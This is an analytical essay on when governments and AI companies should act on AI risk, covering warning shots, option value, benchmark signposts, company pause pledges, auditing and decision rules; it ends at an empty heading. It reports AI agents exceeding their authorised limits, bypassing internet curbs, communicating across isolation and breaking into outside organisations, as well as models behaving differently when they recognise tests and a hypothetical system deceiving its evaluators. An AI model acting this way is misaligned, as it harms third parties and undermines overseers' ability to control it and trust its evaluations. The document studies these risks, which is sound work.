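Many people who would wait expect a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that alarms everyone while there is still time to act. *Will there be warning shots?*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It, gives several reasons not to count on one. An AI capable of taking over for good wouldn't make a clumsy attempt first, so any survivable disaster would probably involve a much weaker system. People could then draw the wrong lesson. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say the world needed better AI to defend against the next one.

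Even a huge shock may not lead to the obvious reform. COVID drew the world's attention to pandemics, and researchers still dispute whether it began with a laboratory accident. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares observe that research that makes viruses more dangerous was still largely unrestricted worldwide as of August 2025. They also note that after September 11, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. They conclude that people use a shock to do what they had already prepared to do, so anyone who hopes to use a warning should start preparing before it comes.

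*Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers pandemics caused by AI, military accidents and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and similarly concludes that it is quite plausible that no such event would produce an adequate response. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* adds that people might pass the point of no return without noticing, while life still seemed good. It defines a convincing warning shot as one after which more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. But planners can't use that definition as a signpost, because nobody can tell whether an event meets it until policymakers have reacted.

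One argument for expecting warnings is that developers replace their models every few months. A model with aims of its own might expect to be replaced and so act before it was capable of succeeding. Weaker systems might then fail visibly many times before a stronger one succeeded. Those failures would be warnings, but they would still be easy to misread.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

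Economists can put a value on waiting before an irreversible decision. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers decisions such as developing a wilderness. An owner who preserves a forest this year can still clear it next year, when they may know more about what lives there, but clearing it now can't be undone. The benefit of being able to decide later with better information is called the quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better immediate commitment.

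Suppose a government is considering handing a public service to an AI system for two years and could not take it back. All the numbers here are invented. If people can control the system, the handover gains $10 billion a year. If they can't, it costs $100 billion in total. The government could also spend the first year testing the system and hand over the service for the second year only if it passes. Let *q* be the chance that the system is uncontrollable and *s* the share of uncontrollable systems that the test catches. If the test never fails a controllable system, the expected value of testing first, in billions of dollars, is

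*W* = 10 × (1 − *q*) − 100 × *q* × (1 − *s*)

| Choice | 10% chance that the system is uncontrollable | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over now | +8 | −40 |
| Never hand over | 0 | 0 |
| Test first, perfect test | +9 | +5 |
| Test first, test catches 90% | +8 | 0 |
| Test first, test catches 50% | +4 | −20 |

With a perfect test, the quasi-option value is $1 billion for the optimist in the first column and $5 billion for the pessimist in the second, and both should wait. If the test catches only half of the uncontrollable systems, the optimist should hand over the service at once and the pessimist should never hand it over. Waiting is best for either of them only if the test catches more than 90 percent of these systems. If losing control cost ten times as much, the pessimist would need a test that caught more than 99 percent.

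The same reasoning can count against restriction, because some of its effects are also hard to reverse. The OECD describes climate policy as having two irreversibilities, the unrecoverable money spent on preventing warming and the warming itself. A government that banned advanced AI could lift the ban later, but it couldn't save people who had already died for lack of a medicine that AI might have helped find. AI researchers might also have moved to other fields, and the agency enforcing the ban might resist giving up its powers. Most of these effects would still be easier to recover from than a permanent loss of control.

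The value of waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not the owner develops the land. That holds for some AI research, such as work on understanding existing models. But if people can learn how to control a more capable system only by building it, they would learn little about it from a complete halt, and a small, reversible trial might be worth more.

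Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect to learn enough in time, so quasi-option value can't justify their treaty. Their case for it depends on their belief that disaster is very likely, as does the case of the pessimist with a poor test. Option value best supports the smaller steps they advise against. A government that traces AI chips and trains inspectors now could still impose a ban in two years, or decide that it didn't need one. If it doesn't take these steps now, the chips may be too widely scattered for a ban to work.

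### What over-preparing costs

Sarma and colleagues describe a common argument for preparing early, and then a reply to it. Under this argument, if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe and everyone would see who had failed to prepare. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, the government will only have trained experts and built testing facilities sooner than necessary.

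Critics of acting early reply that over-preparing can do more harm than its supporters assume. Money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones. Large companies can afford to comply with a badly designed rule more easily than start-ups can, and rules that discourage open-source development may leave a few laboratories with most of the power. Restrictions could also weaken tools that defend against attacks. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued, so officials can easily overlook these losses when they picture a catastrophe. And if the chance of catastrophe justifies every precaution, officials have no way to decide when they have done enough.

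This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a terrible outcome settles the matter by itself. It is much less effective against Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the outcome is both terrible and likely, and would accept all these drawbacks to avoid it. The disagreement is then once again about how likely the outcome is.

Even so, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments planning for security assume the shorter of the plausible timelines rather than wait, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would do far more harm than developing the ability to test for it earlier than needed. They also warn that many preparations would not be ready in time under the shortest forecasts. Their reply therefore applies to costly restrictions, and it leaves a strong case for acting early where the action is cheap and the lead time is long.

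### How quickly signposts expire

The case for waiting depends on the quality of the signs that planners can watch. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues drew up a table of indicators that governments could follow. They recorded in it that the best models remained well below expert level on two demanding tests: ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to resist memorisation, and FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The ARC-AGI-2 entry was already doubtful, because elsewhere in the same report they gave scores of roughly 85 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and roughly 70 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as of 20 February.

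In March, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, released a harder successor that people solve completely. *ARC-AGI-3* reported a best AI score of 0.50 percent. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 percent. Scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose similarly, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

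| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |

The FrontierMath scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI, which runs the test, replaced the original 50 problems in this tier with a corrected set of 43. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. After September's result, Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

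If a government had planned to act once a model scored 25 percent on ARC-AGI-3, it would have had to act on 24 July, when Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent. The best score had doubled 41 days later. Scores also depended on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9 percent on the same day with software that used features designed by OpenAI. Officials with a trigger of 80 percent could have argued either way about whether the model had reached it.

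Signposts closer to loss of control have problems too. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their longer timelines when AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own. Two working weeks are 80 hours, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so its tests could not reliably show when a model had reached this trigger.

Sarma and colleagues' other example is the point at which AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. This isn't quite the same measure, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. But it can still serve as a signpost, and one more doubling would take it past 50 percent. A government that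 reviewed it once a year could easily learn months late that it had passed that point.

A benchmark that is now too easy may still have been useful as a warning. If planners had attached a response to a score of 25 percent on ARC-AGI-3, models would have triggered it before the test became too easy. Planners need to choose a trigger well inside the range that a test can measure, and have the next test ready before models reach the top of that range.

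### Tests that a model may recognise

All these tests assume that a model behaves during a test as it would elsewhere. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI models for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and read the reasoning the models wrote out before acting. The models often wrote that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less frequent. A good result might therefore partly reflect the model's recognition of the test.

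Wasil and colleagues describe what this could lead to in a hypothetical scenario. A company has an AI system that speeds up its research tenfold and can tell when the company is evaluating it. The system appears helpful, but the evaluators don't believe they could detect a lie. The company uses it internally anyway because it fears that a less careful rival would overtake it. The scenario illustrates a danger and is not evidence that any real system has behaved this way.

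A model that recognises the test lowers *s*, the share of uncontrollable systems that the test catches, in the table of choices about the public service. The share probably falls most for the systems that matter most, since a model needs some skill to recognise a test and hide its behaviour. A developer might have a test that caught 95 percent of today's uncontrollable systems and still not know how many of next year's it would catch. This supports the early position, but only for signposts that depend on a model's behaviour. It doesn't apply to signposts such as the computing power a developer used to train a model, which the model can't change by behaving well in a test.

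### How long the incidents of 2026 took to surface

Incidents offer a more direct check on how soon people notice a problem. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published its account in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) covered breaches during evaluations that Anthropic had set up incorrectly.

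OpenAI made further disclosures in September. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* reported on events over the summer. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reported on an agent that bypassed limits on its internet access during training.

| Incident | Date of event | Developer knew | Public disclosure |
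|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; OpenAI's full report on 26 August |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents probe US government sites | Summer | By 25 September | By 25 September |
| OpenAI agent gets round internet limits | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September |

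OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible for the Hugging Face attack nine days after it started and seven days after it ended. The full report came 37 days after that. The earliest of Anthropic's breaches became public three to four months after it happened. Anthropic may have known about it well before then, so this is an upper limit on how long detection took. For the September incident, detection and disclosure together took at most five days. For the government sites, the only date given is "summer", which is too vague to calculate a delay.

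In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Activity on this scale can go unrecognised for a week, so a developer can't assume that it will be the first to notice. Wasil and colleagues had proposed placing government auditors inside AI companies, interviewing staff regularly and running a hotline for emergency reports, which might shorten such delays.

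A delay in detection has the same effect on a plan as a longer lead time. The company with the AI agents set its first trigger at 22,000 changes a year, six months before its tipping point. Suppose its count of changes were four months out of date, about as long as the earliest Anthropic breach took to become public. The company would need to start ten months ahead, when the agents were actually making about 17,000 changes a year. If the agents' workload doubled every four months instead of every year, it would need to start at about 5,500. The agents already make 10,000, so in that case the company should have started before it drew up the plan.

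Even an adaptive plan sometimes requires acting before any warning. If detecting a problem and responding to it would take longer than the time left before the tipping point, planners who wait for the trigger will act too late. People who accept this reasoning can still disagree about whether it applies to AI as a whole, because nobody knows where AI's tipping point is.

The incidents can't settle that question. People stopped the agents or ended the runs, so control was not lost for good. We also can't tell how often such incidents happen, because nobody has published the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. The table includes only incidents that were discovered, and the ones that take longest to find are the most likely to be missing, so the typical delay could be much longer than these dates suggest.

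AI systems broke into real organisations, people found out, and the damage was limited. These incidents count against the strongest version of the claim that no warning will come. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the systems involved were weak and that a superintelligence wouldn't be caught. That may be true, but warnings can come from earlier systems even if none comes from the most dangerous one.

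### Triggers for review and trip wires

Sarma and colleagues seem to give governments conflicting advice about warning signs. They recommend explicit triggers for reassessment, tied to things people can observe, but warn against treating their indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. They point out that AI systems have passed professional examinations and beaten one benchmark after another without a dramatic change in policy after any single milestone. They also doubt that anyone can specify the right thresholds in advance or foresee what response will be needed.

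The two recommendations are compatible if a trigger requires officials to review their plans but doesn't dictate what they decide. For example, a government might agree to reconsider its AI policy within two weeks of a model completing a month-long project on its own. A faulty test would then not automatically set off a harmful response. But the review uses up part of the warning time, and officials may disagree about what the test result means.

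Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty contains a possible compromise. If a delay would create a security risk, the head of the agency could lower the limits on training immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's council approved it. A government could design a trigger the same way. Reaching the trigger would impose a temporary restriction, and officials would have a month to decide whether to keep it. A false alarm would lead to a month of restrictions, but if the danger were real, the restriction would limit it while officials argued.

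Officials should decide which warning signs to act on without strong evidence by considering how much harm a false alarm would do. Suspending one system's access to live databases for a month disrupts little enough that weak evidence can justify it. Before halting all large training runs in a country, officials would want either stronger evidence or a prior belief that the danger is great.

### Gradual erosion and abrupt loss

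Signposts suit a gradual loss of control better than an abrupt one. If a hospital slowly loses the ability to run its wards without AI, quarterly drills without it will show staff taking longer each time. Noticing a few weeks late does little harm, and the hospital can still hire and retrain people. The drills measure what the staff can do, so they work even if an AI system behaves differently when it recognises a test.

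With gradual erosion, it is hard to get anyone to treat the sign as important. A slower drill is easy to explain away and may never look urgent. An agreed trigger helps because managers decide how slow is too slow before they have a reason to excuse the result.

An abrupt loss of control might leave no time between the first clear sign and the event. Tests of a model's behaviour are least reliable in this case, and even a nine-day delay in detection could be too long. Planners can still track warning factors such as how much computing power developers use and how much access they give their systems. These factors indicate how exposed people are but not how close a disaster is, so planners who don't know where the threshold lies have to set limits by judgment. The limits have to be in force before a system can cause an abrupt loss, so planners would have to impose them without the evidence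 that would convince everyone they were needed.

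## Whether organisations act when a trigger is reached

A trigger set early enough helps only if somebody acts on it, and acting usually means spending money or losing a lead over competitors. AI developers are the best test case because they published their triggers in advance and some of their models approached or reached them in 2026. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own documents, which show what the companies promised more reliably than how well they kept those promises.

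### Anthropic's new policy

Anthropic committed in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that commitment.

Anthropic (2026) announced the change to its policy before any model had forced it to pause. It explained that it wanted to make the change before reaching the higher levels, because a single company might be unable to build the safeguards those levels called for. It cited a RAND report that described the strongest standard of protection against state hackers as "currently not possible". It also blamed ambiguous thresholds and a political climate hostile to regulation.

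The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises a delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. This is roughly a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or that doubles the pace of AI progress.

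- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

In a close race with a less careful rival, Anthropic may still pause, but it hasn't promised to.

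### OpenAI's Critical model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) included a stricter promise to halt further development of any model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability until OpenAI had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model has this capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

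On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls and let the rest continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, for the latest models intended for release. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned training run.

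OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September it declared Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), and two days later it released the model. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cybersecurity features.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how strictly one reads it. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development in early August, when it was still working out its safeguards and could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI could reply that the rule applied only once it had confirmed the level, and that the safeguards were ready by then. But OpenAI itself decided when Astra became Critical and whether the safeguards were good enough.

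OpenAI also had not set a clear pass mark. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of whether users could trick it into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, up from 59 percent for its predecessor. This is a large improvement, but outsiders can't tell whether it is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 framework, had already objected that it was unclear how much assurance would suffice, even for the lower "High" level.

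### Responses to incidents

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It then decided case by case what could resume. The framework's promises to halt depended on a model's capabilities, and an attack on another company during a test wasn't among the conditions. OpenAI gave both the break-in and Astra's possible Critical status as reasons for slowing down in August, so the two-week pause was only partly a response to a prepared trigger.

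Anthropic also paused work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. It chose to pause even though its policy didn't require it to in these circumstances and it had dropped its pledge in February.

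In September OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got round limits on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India, it then paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) said the company had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

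| Case in 2026 | Trigger stated beforehand | Reached? | Promised action | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy revision, February | Next capability level without adequate safeguards | No | Pause development and deployment | Dropped the general promise |
| OpenAI's Astra, August to September | Critical cybersecurity capability | Possibly by 7 August; confirmed 1 September | Halt development until it had specified Critical-level safeguards | Paused part of the work, added safeguards, released the model with restrictions |
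| OpenAI's two-week training pause, summer | Critical capability, but none for a break-in | Possibly | Halt development, for Critical capability only | Paused some training and held back its largest run |
| Anthropic's training pause, summer | None for an incident | Not applicable | None | Paused riskier training for several weeks |
| OpenAI's wider pause, September | Unresolved security alert | Unclear | Pause the activity concerned | Stopped one run, then paused other work involving tools |
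| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Insufficient safeguards in a High or Critical model | Apparently, from press reports | Withhold release | Shelved the release |

The Astra restrictions and the shelving of GPT-6.1 come closest to a prepared response. OpenAI had a general rule against releasing a dangerous model without sufficient safeguards, but the decision still depended on its own judgment. The companies largely improvised the other pauses after something had gone wrong.

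The improvised responses were at least as strong as the planned ones. OpenAI stopped a whole category of work across its research clusters after the break-in, but stopped only the Astra work that fell short of the new controls after the possible Critical finding. This suggests companies will act when the harm is visible and has a victim outside the company. A plan can't rely on that if the first visible harm might be irreversible.

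OpenAI turned part of its improvised response into a rule. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying behaviour. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a better trigger than many capability thresholds because doubt leads to a pause instead of more debate.

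### How firm the commitments were

Mengesha says company policies contain "firm pre-commitments" to halt or withhold deployment if the required safeguards are missing. For Anthropic, Mengesha cites the 2023 policy, but the description no longer fits Anthropic's current policy.

Even the earlier promise was less firm than it looked. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could always revise it and had reserved the right to drop important commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving many people the impression that it couldn't back out.

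In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to halt but leaves itself several ways to avoid doing so. It could change its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar protections, according to the news report *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). Its leaders can also reject the advice of the internal safety group that reviews safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, with its models approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. The new policy may be stricter, but a promise that OpenAI can revise when the trigger is about to be reached is closer to a statement of intent than a firm commitment.

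### Competition and the threshold experiments

A company that pauses alone takes on all the disadvantages of pausing and can't be sure that anyone else will become more careful. Anthropic argues that if responsible developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Karnofsky adds that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. This argument could be true even though it suits companies that want to continue.

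Uncertainty about where a catastrophic threshold lies makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites climate experiments as evidence that cooperation collapses when people are unsure either where the threshold is or what would happen if they crossed it. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found this only for uncertainty about the threshold's location.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), cooperation held up when players didn't know how much they would lose if their common fund fell short, but collapsed when they didn't know how much the fund needed. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), the paper Mengesha cites, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range within which the threshold could fall. Groups often avoided catastrophe when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide.

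An example shows why the two kinds of uncertainty differ. Suppose ten companies can buy safety measures that cost $1 million each, and a disaster will cost every company $50 million unless they buy 100 measures in total. If they have already bought 99, the company that buys the last one saves itself $50 million.

Now suppose the number of measures needed could be anything from 51 to 150, with every number equally likely. Within that range, each extra measure cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth $500,000 to the company that buys the measure, which is half the measure's price. It is worth $5 million to the ten companies together, but no company has a financial reason to buy the measure alone.

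Uncertainty about the damage doesn't have this effect. If the companies know they need 100 measures but think the disaster is equally likely to cost each of them $25 million or $75 million, the last measure still saves its buyer $50 million on average.

For AI, this means that finding out where the danger begins could do more for cooperation than further proof of how bad a disaster would be. The experiments can't show how large the effect would be among AI companies, because they differ in size and can earn a great deal by staying ahead. Some may also doubt that any catastrophic threshold exists.

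### Disputed measurements

Anthropic's experience with biological risk shows that it can be hard to tell whether a model near a threshold has crossed it. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

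Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025 without waiting for proof that they were needed. So a company can act on an ambiguous result when the response is not too burdensome. Persuading governments and competitors to act on the same evidence proved much harder.

Measurements of AI's contribution to AI research are no clearer. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed one of its thresholds for automating research, but admitted in its log of policy updates that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

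The company then revised its definition of the main research threshold in April and again in July. Under the July version, a model doesn't cross the threshold merely because AI progress would have been much slower without it. If AI tools tripled the speed of research while a chip shortage cut it to a third, the overall pace would stay the same, and the threshold wouldn't be crossed unless the models could replace the entire research staff. This definition makes sense if the purpose is to detect runaway acceleration, but a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research, and lose much of its ability to check the work, without reaching the threshold.

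A company also has a reason to interpret its measurements favourably when the required response would harm its business. Karnofsky reports "an enormous amount of pressure" inside Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked the relevant capabilities. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he helped write the new policy, and outsiders can't easily check his assessment.

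### The cost of false alarms

False alarms are disruptive even when a trigger affects only one task. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI also estimated that its internal monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitored.

When real problems are rare, most alerts can be false even if the monitor is good. Suppose one run in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches every dangerous run but also flags 1 percent of the safe ones. It will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. Staff who have dismissed 100 false alarms may well dismiss the next alert even if it is real and a rule requires them to pause when in doubt.

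A false alarm that stops a whole company would do more damage. Karnofsky worries that if Anthropic paused while the evidence was still ambiguous, most people would think it was crying wolf and take its next warning less seriously. Mengesha adds that companies resist precise triggers partly because vague ones leave managers freer to respond to competitors. A company can therefore have both an honest reason to keep a threshold vague, avoiding false alarms, and a selfish one, staying free to compete, and outsiders may be unable to tell which mattered more.

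### When a trigger deserves to be dropped

Some triggers are badly chosen, and a company that followed them would waste effort or make things worse. Anthropic originally planned to tighten its safeguards automatically once a model showed a certain ability to copy itself and keep itself running. In 2024 it decided that the level of ability it had specified didn't justify the stricter safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. It also stopped requiring a full set of evaluations every three months, because the schedule left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

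Karnofsky argues more broadly that a rigid promise can direct attention to the wrong problem. Anthropic's security commitments focused on preventing the theft of its models, and he suspects that the company neglected more routine security as a result. He thinks targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. A promise to make models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons succeeded because people across the company could see what they had to do. The promise of safeguards for the higher levels created little urgency because those safeguards seemed so far out of reach.

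This is a convincing reason to change the details of a policy, but a less convincing one to drop the pause, because the pledge was meant for the case in which the company couldn't build the safeguards in time. Karnofsky answers that a pause by one company wouldn't make the world safer if the others carried on. The dispute is about whether pausing alone reduces the risk, and a better threshold wouldn't settle it.

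The pauses of 2026 offer limited evidence. OpenAI held back its largest training run until 28 August and still released Astra within a week of restarting it, so a leading company can withstand a pause of a few weeks in some of its work. Nobody has tried the kind of pause Karnofsky was considering, which might last years.

A planner can still ask whether a company revised its trigger before the trigger applied, explained why publicly and replaced it with another observable trigger. Anthropic made its February revision before the trigger applied and gave its reasons publicly, although its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. It only partly replaced the trigger with another observable one. Outside the two situations in which it promises a delay, Anthropic now relies on regular risk reports and on public goals against which it grades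 itself. Karnofsky acknowledges that nothing in the policy guarantees that the reports or goals will be good. He hopes that outsiders will compare what different companies publish and put pressure on the weaker ones.

### Auditors, bonds and legal duties

An outside auditor could make it harder for a company to deny that it had reached a trigger. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts check developers' safety claims using confidential information, including staff interviews and records of decisions. They describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

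In Astra's case, an auditor could have checked whether the work that continued in August met the new security controls. The auditor would have had to update the conclusion regularly, since Brundage and colleagues expect some findings to become misleading within days or weeks. They also want to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors.

Anthropic's own arrangements are much more limited. The company requires outside review of a risk report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. It also requires one if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that receives the reports alongside the board, asks for a public or private review. In a public review, the reviewers can publish their disagreements, which could embarrass the company. They couldn't enforce a pause, because the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make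 the final decision.

Mengesha's proposed bonds would add a financial penalty for ignoring a trigger. Let *C* be the cost of pausing, *B* the size of the bond and *r* the chance that outsiders find out that the company reached the trigger and did nothing. Considering only these costs, the company has a reason to pause if *r* × *B* exceeds *C*. If a pause costs $500 million and outsiders have a 50 percent chance of finding out, the bond has to exceed $1 billion. If auditors raise that chance to 90 percent, a bond of about $560 million is enough.

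A bond without auditors could backfire because it would increase the pressure that Karnofsky describes. A company that admitted reaching its trigger would have to choose between an expensive pause and losing the bond, and it could avoid both by interpreting the test results favourably.

Legal duties are harder for a company to revise, but the existing ones are limited. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Karnofsky sees no sign that governments are close to requiring specific, demanding safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. A law that only held companies to their own frameworks might encourage them to promise less.

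To avoid this, the law itself would have to set a minimum trigger and response. A legal minimum could also help with the problem in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. Nobody knows exactly where an AI catastrophe begins, but a government can choose a clear line and penalise companies that cross it. Companies would then know what they have to do and could expect competitors within that government's reach to face the same rule. Regulators who later moved the line would have to publish their reasons, to show that they weren't giving in to a company about to cross it.

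## A worked comparison, and the choice between robustness and expected value

Even if every company acted as soon as it reached a trigger, a government would still have to decide whether to rely on triggers, restrict AI now, or prepare safeguards for the date it thinks most likely. The example below compares these three plans. Its numbers are invented, so it can show how the choice works but not which plan is right for AI.

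### Four plans in four futures

The government's loss is the cost of its safeguards, plus 100 if people lose control of AI. It considers four futures:

- slow: AI advances so gradually that nothing threatens control during the years the plan covers
- expected: AI's capabilities double every four months, and without safeguards people lose control on the forecast date
- fast: capabilities double every two months, and the danger comes well before the forecast date
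- abrupt: people lose control before any of the government's signposts has reached its trigger

Light monitoring costs 2 and prevents nothing. Safeguards timed to the expected scenario cost 15 and are ready by the forecast date, which is too late in the fast and abrupt futures. Early restriction costs 40 and works in all four futures. The trigger plan costs 8 for standby capacity, such as trained inspectors and a tested shutdown procedure, and another 12 if a signpost reaches its trigger and the government responds.

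| Loss | Slow | Expected | Fast | Abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light monitoring | 2 | 102 | 102 | 102 |
| Timed safeguards | 15 | 15 | 115 | 115 |
| Early restriction | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Trigger plan | 8 | 20 | 120 | 108 |

The trigger plan does worst in the fast future, where the government pays for its response and people lose control anyway. In the abrupt future, nothing triggers the response, so the government at least avoids paying the 12 for it.

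The lowest loss available is 2 in the slow future, 15 in the expected one and 40 in each of the other two. A plan's regret in each future is its loss there minus the lowest loss available.

| Regret | Slow | Expected | Fast | Abrupt | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light monitoring | 0 | 87 | 62 | 62 | 87 |
| Timed safeguards | 13 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Early restriction | 38 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
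| Trigger plan | 6 | 5 | 80 | 68 | 80 |

The trigger plan isn't the best plan in any future. It comes close in the slow and expected futures but does badly in the other two.

### How the rule decides the winner

People who agree on every number in these tables can still choose different plans.

| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Lowest loss in the expected scenario | Timed safeguards (15) |
| Smallest worst loss (maximin) | Early restriction (40) |
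| Smallest maximum regret (minimax regret) | Early restriction (38) |
| Loss of 25 or less in the most futures | Timed safeguards and trigger plan (two each) |
| Regret of 25 or less in the most futures | Early restriction (three) |

The last two rules are forms of satisficing, or looking for a plan that is good enough. They lead to opposite conclusions about early restriction. It never meets the loss limit, because its loss is always 40, but it meets the regret limit in every future except the slow one.

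Each of these rules leaves out something important. A loss limit of 25 makes losses of 40 and 120 equally unacceptable, although people keep control of AI in one case and lose it in the other. Minimax regret doesn't depend on likelihood, so it would still favor early restriction if the fast and abrupt futures together had a one-in-a-million chance.

Maximin can even favour doing almost nothing. If early restriction also failed in the abrupt future, with a loss of 140, every plan would lead to loss of control in at least one future. Light monitoring would then have the smallest worst-case loss because it costs the least.

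### Putting odds on the futures

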